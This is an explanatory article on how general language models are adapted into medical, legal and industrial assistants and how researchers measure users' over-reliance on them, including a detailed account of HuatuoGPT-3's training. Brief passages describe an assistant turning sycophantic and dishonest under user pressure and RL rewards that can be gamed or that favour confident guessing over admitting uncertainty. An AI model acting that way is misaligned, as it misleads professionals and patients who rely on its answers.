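# Domain-tuned language model assistants and user over-reliance

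## How a general model becomes a domain assistant, and what counts as over-reliance

A domain assistant is a language model that a company or research group has adapted to serve one profession or subject, such as medicine, law or customer support. Developers start with a general *base model*, a neural network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, were set by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly public text. This model can already discuss drug interactions or contract law, but developers specialise it because it has never processed a hospital's own protocols or a law firm's files, its training text ends at some date, and it writes for a general reader.

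An assistant's usefulness depends as much on the person reading its answers as on the model. Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. It is useful to a doctor who catches the five errors, but a doctor who acts on every answer will make five mistakes. Acting on those wrong answers is over-reliance, and testing the model alone cannot detect it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that research on medical assistants has mostly studied models and their readers separately.

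### Five ways to specialise a model

A general model can be adapted to a domain by changing its weights, through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or by leaving them fixed and using instructions and retrieval. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical models, and the main practical difference it describes is in the resources required. Retraining fits a model closely to its field but needs a lot of computing and data, while the methods that keep the weights frozen are flexible and need little of either.

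Instructions are the cheapest way to adapt a model. The operator writes a *system prompt*, a text that the software places before every user's question. It might tell the model that its readers are pharmacists and that it must ask for a patient's weight before suggesting a dose. Medical prompts often tell the model to list the possible diagnoses and compare them before it answers. An operator can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, and each question costs only slightly more to run because the model has more text to process. But instructions mostly redirect the knowledge and skills the model already has, and they can add only as many facts as fit in the prompt.

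Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around that limit by selecting facts for each question. Software first cuts a library of guidelines, judgments or manuals into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way, finds the nearest passages and pastes them into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from them, usually with citations. In "agentic" versions, the system also checks whether the passages are sufficient and, if they aren't, searches again with a reworded query. The operator can update the library without changing the model, and the reader can look up the sources. However, the model may still cite sources for claims they don't support.

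Retrieval costs more per question, because the model has to process all those passages. Whether that is expensive overall depends on what a wrong answer costs. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, worked this out for car manuals and fault reports at BMW. Their expected cost of a usable answer is

$$C = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1 - R(1-S)}$$

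where $G$ is the cost of running the system once, $V$ the cost of a person checking the answer, $H$ the cost of a person doing the job by hand, $S$ the share of answers that are right, and $R$ the chance that a user who got a bad answer tries again. They put $V$ at $0.10 and $H$ at $1. Retrieval raised $G$ but raised $S$ by enough to come out cheapest. The formula has a quiet assumption in it, which is that whoever pays for the check always finds the error. A user who waves a wrong answer through costs nothing extra in this accounting.

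*Continued pretraining* trains the base model to predict the next word, as in its original training, but on text from one field. The text doesn't need labels, but a lot of it is needed. EHR-R1, a model for hospital records, was trained on 3.5 million patient records. The model learns the field's vocabulary and facts this way, but not how to answer questions, so developers usually fine-tune it afterward.

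In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. The main expense is producing these examples. Answers that physicians write or verify are the best and most expensive, so many projects have a stronger model write the answers, including the reasoning steps, and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model may copy the stronger model's mistakes as well as its skill, so some developers check the stronger model's reasoning before training on it.

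*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model without example answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can be as simple as right or wrong on a multiple-choice question. For open questions, a developer may use a *rubric reward*, in which a second model checks the answer against a written list of criteria. Generating and grading many answers is expensive, and there is a risk that the grading rewards something other than what a clinician needs, because the model gets better at whatever earns points.

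Developers combine these methods freely. Many recent medical models went through SFT and then RL, and developers can add retrieval to any of them. It is not settled which method adds most. Sturm and colleagues found that retrieval beat fine-tuning throughout, whereas *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports the reverse for a small medical model on US licensing-exam questions, where retrieving from a textbook-style library gave no significant help. The material may explain the difference. BMW's fault reports are full of part numbers and codes that no public text contains, so a model can hardly answer from them unless they are in its prompt, whereas the public text that models train on covers exam medicine extensively.

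### LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialised version is a full-sized new model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and training a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$, the adapted version is

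$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product $BA$ is the same size as $W_0$, so the two can be added. The *rank*, $r$, is small, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the base model's exact behaviour.

A typical matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, and full fine-tuning would train all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains $B$ and $A$, which hold 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together. That is one for every 128 in the original. This limits the correction to a combination of at most 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs no more than that, and in their tests LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

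After training, the developer can merge the correction into $W_0$, so the specialised model runs no slower than the base model. LoRA has made it possible for individuals to specialise models. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026), an independent researcher, used consumer graphics hardware to make healthcare, legal and finance versions of three small models. Paramkusham set $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$ and trained between 0.24% and 0.41% of the weights.

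### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Further training can shift three properties that people often run together. A lawyer's questions show the difference.

*Accuracy* is how well an answer matches the facts. If the lawyer asks how long a client has to appeal and the assistant answers 60 days when the statute allows 30, the answer is inaccurate. It is also a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

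*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a lawyer collects 100 answers that the assistant gave with 90% confidence. If about 90 are correct, the assistant is well calibrated; if only 70 are, it is overconfident. A mediocre assistant can be well calibrated, and a lawyer may find it more useful than a better one that sounds equally sure of everything, because she can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

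*Honesty* is the match between what the model states and what it "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, without pressure to say anything else. A model lies when it states something different from that belief so that the reader will accept the statement as true. Suppose the assistant says a clause is unenforceable every time the lawyer asks neutrally, but agrees that the clause will hold once she mentions that she has already assured her client it will. That is dishonest, and it is also *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The 60-day answer was not a lie if the assistant gives 60 days however she asks.

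A sycophantic answer is not always a lie. A user's plausible argument may also change how the model answers neutral questions, in which case its statement still matches its belief. For this reason, MASK excludes prompts that present supposed new evidence.

Labels in the literature are loose enough to mislead. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers from language models. Paramkusham reports scores on it as "factual calibration", and developers have offered truthfulness tests of this sort as evidence of honesty. The MASK paper argues that such tests mostly measure accuracy. That seems right on the definitions above, since the score depends on whether the answers are true. In the paper's own tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

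### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance is a behavior of the user, not the model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) gives the common definition: adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. *Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring help that was right. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself, is one of several causes of over-reliance. A doctor with ninety seconds per patient, for example, may have no such bias and still accept a wrong answer because there is no time to check it.

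*Appropriate reliance* means telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds a stricter test, which is that the person and the assistant together must do better than either would alone. Someone who accepts all the advice can't pass this test, because their results only match the assistant's.

Trust differs from reliance in that it is an attitude rather than an act. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice anyway, for lack of anything better. People who trust an adviser in general also sometimes reject a particular suggestion.

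People can use an assistant heavily without over-relying on it. If a system is right 99% of the time and its user 50%, and the user can't spot any pattern in the system's errors, then accepting every answer is the best available policy. Usage records also don't show whether people check the answers they accept. If two paralegals each accept 98 correct answers in a row, and only one reads the cited cases, their records are identical until the assistant gets an answer wrong. A study of over-reliance therefore has to include cases where the researcher knows the assistant is wrong, because counts of logins or accepted suggestions can't reveal the difference.

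### Two fractions: RAIR and RSR

Even when researchers know which advice was wrong, a doctor's final answer doesn't show whether the advice misled them, because they may have been wrong before seeing it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They keep only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and compute two fractions from them.

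*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the user was wrong and the assistant right. It is the share of them in which the user switched to the right answer:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{user wrong at first, advice right, user right at the end}}{\text{user wrong at first, advice right}}$$

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the user was right and the assistant wrong. It is the share of them in which the user kept the right answer:

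$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{user right at first, advice wrong, user right at the end}}{\text{user right at first, advice wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. A user with extreme automation bias, who accepts all advice, would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. The scores are reversed for a user who never changes their initial answer.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, set this scheme beside the older practice of judging only the advice and the final answer. Eight combinations are possible:

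| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older count | RAIR and RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers RAIR |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | raises RAIR |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers RSR |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | raises RSR |
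| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

Both fractions leave out half the table because advice that merely repeats the user's own view can't show whether the user relied on it. That reason is valid, but omitting the top row is still a real loss because it excludes cases where the assistant confirms a doctor's error. The patient is no better off in those cases, and the doctor may then be less likely to ask a colleague.

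A single combined score can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations were associated with higher relative AI reliance (RAIR) than explanations listing influential features, but with lower relative self-reliance (RSR) than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score, but participants did not override wrong advice more often than they did without explanations.

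### How researchers measure reliance

The before-and-after design that RAIR and RSR require is now standard; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it. It shows how the advice affected each answer a person gave. But it makes people answer before they see any advice, which a busy professional typing a question into an assistant usually hasn't done. Having already recorded an answer may well make it easier to resist wrong advice. Some experiments show people the advice from the start, which is closer to ordinary use, but then researchers can't tell who changed their mind.

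These experiments also tend to contain far more errors than real use would. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with a system that was 86% accurate, and chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half. Without selection like this, there would be too few errors to study, but it makes a participant's overall accuracy in the experiment weak evidence of their accuracy at work.

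Other researchers plant the errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot to whose replies they had added plausible falsehoods. They then checked the submitted work for those falsehoods. This method suits open-ended work such as writing, where there may be no first answer to compare with the final one, and the researcher knows where every error is. It can't show how often such errors occur in practice, or whether natural ones are as easy to notice. The final text doesn't show whether someone checked a falsehood and was fooled or just pasted it, so Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling and copying. Participants were told to use the chatbot and knew that careless work might cost them part of their pay, so the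 setting encouraged both use and diligence.

*Withdrawal* tests measure whether using an assistant leaves people less able to work without it. People use the assistant for a while, then do the same kind of task alone. If they do worse than a comparable group that never had it, they have probably lost skill or failed to acquire it. Without that comparison group, a drop in performance may show only that the tool was useful. Ibrahim and colleagues call the long-run pattern overdependence and distinguish it from over-reliance on a single answer, because either can occur without the other. For example, a student who copies only correct solutions all term has accepted no errors, but may still fail the exam because they haven't learned to solve the problems alone.

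The easiest way to study reliance is to ask users about it. Questionnaires record trust, confidence and how much people think they rely on an assistant, and they reach working professionals who would be hard to recruit for a laboratory study. But they are a weak measure of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that users may report high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. Users also can't report that they accepted a wrong answer if they didn't notice it was wrong.

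Most of the experimental evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mainly lay people or online crowd workers. A trained doctor or lawyer has more knowledge to help them catch errors, but probably has less time to check.

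## HuatuoGPT-3: training a medical model by reinforcement learning

HuatuoGPT-3 is a pair of open medical language models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, from a group led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the training in detail from start to finish. They started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of general models. Most developers of medical models use SFT and then RL, but Chen and colleagues skipped SFT. They suspected that SFT, which trains a model to copy example answers, makes the model's own answers less varied and so leaves RL fewer to choose from.

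The researchers call their method OnePO, for one-stage policy optimization (in RL, the "policy" is the model being trained). They tested it in controlled experiments on a small general model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then used more data and newer Qwen models for the two models they released. *HuatuoGPT-3-32B*, an older model from the same group, FreedomIntelligence, is a different model despite the shared name.

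### Exam questions, case reports and their rewards

The controlled experiments used 20,000 tasks. Half were difficult multiple-choice medical exam questions from two public collections. One question asks which of four surgeons gave his name to the radical cure of hernia. Software checks the letter the model picks against the answer key and gives a reward only if it is right.

The other half look more like a clinician's work. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat wrote each task from a published case report, along with a rubric of up to eight criteria. In one task, the model must write a letter referring a 28-year-old woman with an aneurysm in her upper arm and poor kidney function to a vascular surgeon. The rubric gives 10 points for opening with a prescribed sentence, 10 for explaining why her kidney function is a reason to avoid a scan with iodine contrast, 8 for summarising her symptoms correctly, and more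 for other criteria, up to a total of 58. It deducts 10 if the letter invents medical history or contradicts her kidney problem.

The reward is the points earned divided by the maximum. A letter that misses only the 8-point criterion on graft material gets 50/58, or 0.86. If the same letter also includes an invented old injury, it gets 40/58, or 0.69. The weights are debatable, since copying the prescribed sentence earns as many points as handling the kidney problem.

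No doctor wrote these rubrics. The researchers used language models to check each one twice against the case report, and discarded 11.6% of the criteria and 7.4% of the tasks as a result. A senior medical student then reviewed 130 of the remaining rubrics and rejected four. The instructions to GPT-5 Chat include a sample rubric to match for quality. As printed, the sample deducts eight points, presumably by mistake, for saying that doctors should confirm a diagnosis of leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease.

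If the model writes eight answers to each of 10,000 open tasks, a grader has to judge 80,000 answers against up to eight criteria each. To save money, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter grader to imitate the judgments of GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model. They measured each grader's agreement with a doctor on 200 judgments using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The small grader scored 0.62 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, so the rewards during training were informative but noisy.

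The two rewards improve partly different skills. Chen and colleagues measured open-ended answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models respond in health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria. Training on exam questions alone raised the small model's score on Medbullets, a set of clinical exam questions, from 30.7 to 64.5, but raised its HealthBench score only from 22.1 to 24.2. Training on rubrics alone raised its HealthBench score to 63.7 and its Medbullets score to 44.8, less than half the Medbullets gain from exam questions. Its score on MedXpertQA, a harder expert-level exam, rose only from 11.7 to 12.5. With both rewards, the model scored 65.4 on HealthBench and 64.0 on Medbullets.

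### Copying a teacher, and learning from trial and error

In SFT, the model learns from answers by a stronger model, the *teacher*. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o$ is the teacher's answer, and $o_t$ is its $t$-th *token*, a word or piece of a word. The term $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token, given the question and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, whether or not the answer is true, so the tokens the model rates least likely affect training most.

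Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5 Chat's answers alone raised the small model's HealthBench score from 22.1 to 30.4, far below GPT-5 Chat's 51.9. Chen and colleagues think the model learned GPT-5 Chat's style but not how to satisfy unseen criteria.

For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of eight answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward $R_i$. GRPO then computes the *advantage* of each answer, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

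$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers to an exam question are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, by maximising

$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \sum_t \min\!\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat{A}_i\big), \qquad r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}$$

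The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the token's probability has grown by 28%, clipping removes the reward for raising it further, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much.

GRPO has trouble with hard questions because if all eight answers are equally bad, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. RL without a teacher still raised the small model's HealthBench score to 59.8, nearly twice the score from SFT. On Medbullets it reached only 48.1, slightly below SFT's 49.7.

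### Two faults in learning from a teacher, and two remedies

One fix is to add a teacher's answer to the group, so that it contains at least one good answer. Researchers had already tried this approach, called *mixed-policy* RL. Chen and colleagues argue that the standard version has two faults.

They call the first one *gradient starvation*. A gradient is the change in the weights that training makes in response to a token. For a teacher token with probability $\pi$, the gradients are proportional to

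$$\text{SFT: } \nabla_\theta \log \pi \qquad\qquad \text{mixed-policy RL: } \hat{A}\,\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$$

The extra factor of $\pi$ shrinks the gradient for words to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model gives a drug's name a probability of 0.001, the factor cuts the gradient to a thousandth. The training signal is therefore weakest for unfamiliar terms, which the model most needs to learn from a teacher.

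OnePO corrects this with a *probability floor*, $c = 0.1$, and a rescaling factor, $g$. For teacher tokens, it uses

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\max(\pi_{\text{old}},\, c)}, \qquad g = \frac{c}{\pi_\theta}$$

and multiplies the clipped objective by $g$. Training treats the $\pi_\theta$ in $g$ as a fixed number, and $g$ applies only to tokens below the floor in answers with a positive advantage. For other tokens it equals 1. Under ordinary clipping, a token at 0.001 would stop at 0.00128 in one update, but the floor lets it climb to 0.128. The rescaling then cancels the extra $\pi$, which leaves a gradient of about $\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. This is as strong as in SFT, but it favours only answers that did better than the group's average. Once a token's probability passes 10%, both corrections switch off.

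The second fault appears later in training. The teacher's answers were written in advance and never change, while the model keeps improving, so eventually they pull it back towards answers worse than its own. Chen and colleagues call this *teacher-distribution anchoring*. They therefore use a teacher's answer only if it earns a strictly higher reward than the best of the model's eight answers, in which case it replaces one of the eight at random. By the end of training, the method had dropped nearly all the teacher's answers. It also made the choice of teacher less important. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lowered the HealthBench score by only 1.2 points.

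Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher:

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePO, complete | 65.4 | 39.1 | 24.9 |
| without the probability floor | 49.1 | 16.7 | 22.5 |
| without rescaling | 57.3 | 30.7 | 21.0 |
| never dropping teacher answers | 52.7 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| RL without a teacher | 59.8 | 25.2 | 20.0 |
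| SFT, then RL | 63.6 | 37.3 | 21.5 |

On HealthBench, each incomplete version scored lower than RL with no teacher, so a teacher's answers can hurt performance if the training handles them badly. The version that never stopped using these answers ended at 52.7, close to the teacher's 51.9, which fits the idea that the model was stuck imitating the teacher.

OnePO's advantage over the conventional route, SFT followed by RL, is much smaller, at 1.8 points on HealthBench, or 2.7 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. Chen and colleagues report one score per method and no margin of error, so chance may account for part of a gap that size. But OnePO scored higher on all six medical tests with both teachers, and on two legal tests in a smaller experiment, so a modest real improvement is likely.

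### The invented medicine

To isolate the first fault, Chen and colleagues invented a drug called "AHA-Medicine". They trained a model on a single question, what the most powerful medicine of 2026 is, and supplied teacher answers naming the drug. The answers described it as an experimental drug that speeds up learning and brings on flashes of insight by coordinating activity across the brain, without indicating that it was fictitious. The model couldn't have come across the drug in its original training. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the results, giving 0.5 for correctly restating the claims about the drug and 1.0 for recognising that it was made up.

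Of the four training methods, only OnePO raised the reward above 0.5. RL without a teacher received no reward because the model never produced the drug's name. Ordinary mixed-policy RL showed the model the name, but the reward still stayed near zero. SFT followed by RL soon reached 0.5 and stayed there, with the model repeating the claims about a drug that doesn't exist. OnePO reached 0.5 within seven training steps, then rose to 1.0 as the model learned to call the drug fictitious.

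Chen and colleagues also tracked the probability the model gave to the drug's name. It rose from an average of about 0.1% per token at the start to about 99% after eight steps of OnePO. When either the floor or the rescaling was removed, the model had still not learned the claims after 100 steps.

The GRPO formula suggests why the model trained by SFT got stuck. Once imitation has made the model almost certain to repeat the claims, all eight answers in a group score 0.5, so every advantage is zero. RL can't reward a sceptical answer that the model never gives. OnePO drops the teacher's answer, which also scores 0.5, as soon as one of the model's own answers scores as high. Presumably this happened early enough that some of the model's answers still expressed doubt.

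Imitation is a worry in medicine because SFT trains a model to reproduce false sentences in the same way as true ones, and later RL may not correct them. The resulting model is not necessarily dishonest, though. Under the MASK benchmark's definition, a model lies only if it contradicts what it says consistently under neutral questioning. This model may give the same false answer however it is asked, which would make the answer an ordinary hallucination learned from a teacher.

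OnePO's success is even less informative about honesty. The researchers knew that the drug was fictitious and gave double points for saying so. In the real training data, GPT-5 Chat wrote the rubrics and, in one set-up, the teacher's answers too, so if it made the same mistake in both, the mistake would earn full points. The model may also have learned only that saying "AHA-Medicine is fictitious" scores well. Chen and colleagues didn't ask it about a real but unfamiliar drug, and a model that dismissed every new drug as fictitious would have passed this test. Oddly, the scoring also gave no credit for replying that no single medicine is the most powerful, which is probably the best answer.

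### HuatuoGPT-3 against its base model and GPT-6 Astra

For the released models, Chen and colleagues expanded the training set to 70,000 tasks: 30,000 exam questions, 20,000 tasks from case reports, and 20,000 from a public collection of tasks with rubrics, half of them not medical. They trained the 27-billion-parameter version from Qwen3.8-27B and say that it surpasses "frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra", which OpenAI released in September 2026.

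| Test | Qwen3.8-27B (base) | HuatuoGPT-3-27B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 33.3 | 71.4 | 62.5 |
| HealthBench | 55.5 | 70.1 | 57.8 |
| Medbullets | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 84.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.8 | 48.1 | 64.4 |

HuatuoGPT-3 beats its base model on every test, which many earlier medical models failed to do. It beats Astra only on the two HealthBench tests. On MedXpertQA, it trails Astra by 16 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 72.0, by 24. So the claim holds for answers marked against a rubric but not for difficult exam questions.

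Astra's figure on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical tasks that physicians wrote, may be slightly low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 64.7, after OpenAI corrected a faulty setup in its own test. HuatuoGPT-3 would still lead by almost seven points, but OpenAI announced a successor to Astra in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The gains are largest where the test most resembles the training. HuatuoGPT-3 gained 38 points over its base on HealthBench Professional and between 3 and 7 on the exams. Its rubric tasks follow the format and scoring rule of HealthBench, and the small grader learned from GPT-4.1, which is also the official grader for the main HealthBench test. Practising a format is fair, and doctors do want an answer to cover the important clinical points. But a general model without that practice may lose marks for leaving out things that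 a doctor wouldn't need.

To check whether their 8-billion-weight model's gain depended on one grader, Chen and colleagues regraded its answers with GPT-5 Chat. The gain over ordinary Qwen3-8B was 23.3 points, compared with 21.3 with GPT-4.1. HealthBench Professional uses a third grader, GPT-5.4. This is decent evidence that the gain isn't a quirk of one grader, but weaker evidence that clinicians would prefer the answers, because all three graders are OpenAI language models and no doctor compared HuatuoGPT-3's answers with those of its rivals.

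OpenAI warns that longer answers can also raise a score without being more useful, because they have more chances to meet positive criteria. It therefore deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Chen and colleagues applied a length deduction on HealthBench Professional but not on the main test, and they don't report how long HuatuoGPT-3's answers were. If the answers averaged about 4,000 characters, OpenAI's deduction would erase the model's lead over Astra on the main test, where Astra's adjusted score is 58.3.

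The smaller models' scores are also puzzling. The best 8-billion-weight model in the controlled experiments and the released 9-billion-weight model both scored 67.2 on HealthBench, but on HealthBench Professional the first scored 37.1 and the second 68.3. The released model had a newer base and more varied training data, and Chen and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the effects of these two changes. The newer base scored only 31.9 before training, however. The headline result is therefore poor evidence for OnePO itself. In the controlled comparison on the same test, OnePO beat SFT followed by RL by 1.3 points.

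### Calibration, sycophancy and users

Chen and colleagues report no hallucination rate and no measure of calibration or sycophancy. They also did not study how doctors or patients use the model's answers. They describe HuatuoGPT-3 as a research prototype that needs rigorous validation by medical professionals before any clinical use, so a study of users may have seemed premature. Tests of the model alone would have been easier to add. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, for example, includes a hallucination test. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI counts explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence as part of progress in health.

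The exam reward gives a specific reason to check calibration. The model gets a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I'm not sure". The rubrics may discourage guessing when they penalise invented facts, as the one for the aneurysm letter does, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure the combined effect. HuatuoGPT-3-27B gets about one in eight Medbullets questions wrong, and nobody has shown whether it sounds less certain on those.

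## Specialised models tested against the models they were made from

A medical model's 75% score on a licensing exam may come entirely from the general model it was built on. To measure what the specialised training added, researchers have to give the same exam to the base model, which lacks only that training. Comparing the medical model with another company's model can't isolate the effect, because the two will also differ in size, design and original training data. HuatuoGPT-3 beat its base model, but many specialised models don't beat theirs.

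### What a fair comparison requires

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of medical questions. The medical models had 7 to 70 billion weights, and most had been further pretrained on articles from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research.

Jeong and colleagues took two precautions that most developers had skipped. The first was to choose the best prompt for each model separately. Small changes in a prompt's layout can change a language model's answers, and the layout that suits one model rarely suits another. A developer who tunes a prompt for the medical model and reuses it for the base model therefore gives the medical model an advantage unrelated to medicine. In the 3-shot setting, where the prompt includes three solved examples, the researchers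 tried up to 110 combinations of layout and examples on each model, using questions they had kept out of the final test.

Jeong and colleagues also allowed for chance. If a medical model answers 152 of 200 questions correctly and its base model answers 148, another 200 questions might well reverse the order. The researchers therefore drew 10,000 random samples of questions from each test, allowing a question to appear more than once in a sample, and recalculated the difference between the models' scores each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely on one side of zero.

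With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of these comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. With no solved examples, they won 9.4%. That figure rose to 70.5% for the same models and questions when the researchers optimised the prompt for the medical model alone and counted any higher score as a win.

The 38.2% loss rate probably overstates how much medical knowledge the models had lost, because much of the damage was to their ability to answer in the required form. Jeong and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model repeated the list of options or picked several. When they forced every model to choose a single letter, losses fell to 14.7% and wins stayed about the same, at 11.2%.

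A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), added questions about real hospital notes. Medical models did worse there, beating their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tying in 16.7% and losing in 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's own training questions, the medical models had a small advantage, averaging 1.6 points, on questions of medical knowledge but not on hospital notes. The researchers also found that six of the nine papers introducing these models had compared the medical model with its base, and none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

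These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the likely reason for them still applies. Common training collections for general models already include PubMed articles, so the base models had probably been trained on much of the material later used to specialise them.

### Medical jargon: Llama 3.1 against UltraMedical

Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested vocabulary, which should be among the skills medical training is most likely to improve. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta with 8 billion weights, with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text.

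In one task, the model was given a term in a sentence from a hospital record and chose its definition from five options. The wrong options were close in meaning to the right one, such as descriptions of two large veins for "aorta". In the other task, the model decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half the terms counted as jargon, so guessing would score 50%. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals.

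| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition (1,495 questions) | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identifying jargon (2,990 questions) | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The gap on definitions could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the words telling the model that it was a clinical assistant. The gap on jargon is better supported. The general model led under all five versions of the prompt, and it led by 6.4 points when each model was given its best version.

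The models made opposite errors on the jargon task. Of the 368 questions that only the general model answered correctly, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon in 367. Of the 197 that only UltraMedical answered correctly, the general model had missed jargon in 196. For example, it took "dressings" in its everyday sense when the word meant wound coverings in the record. Medical tuning seems to have made UltraMedical treat almost any word in a clinical sentence as a technical term.

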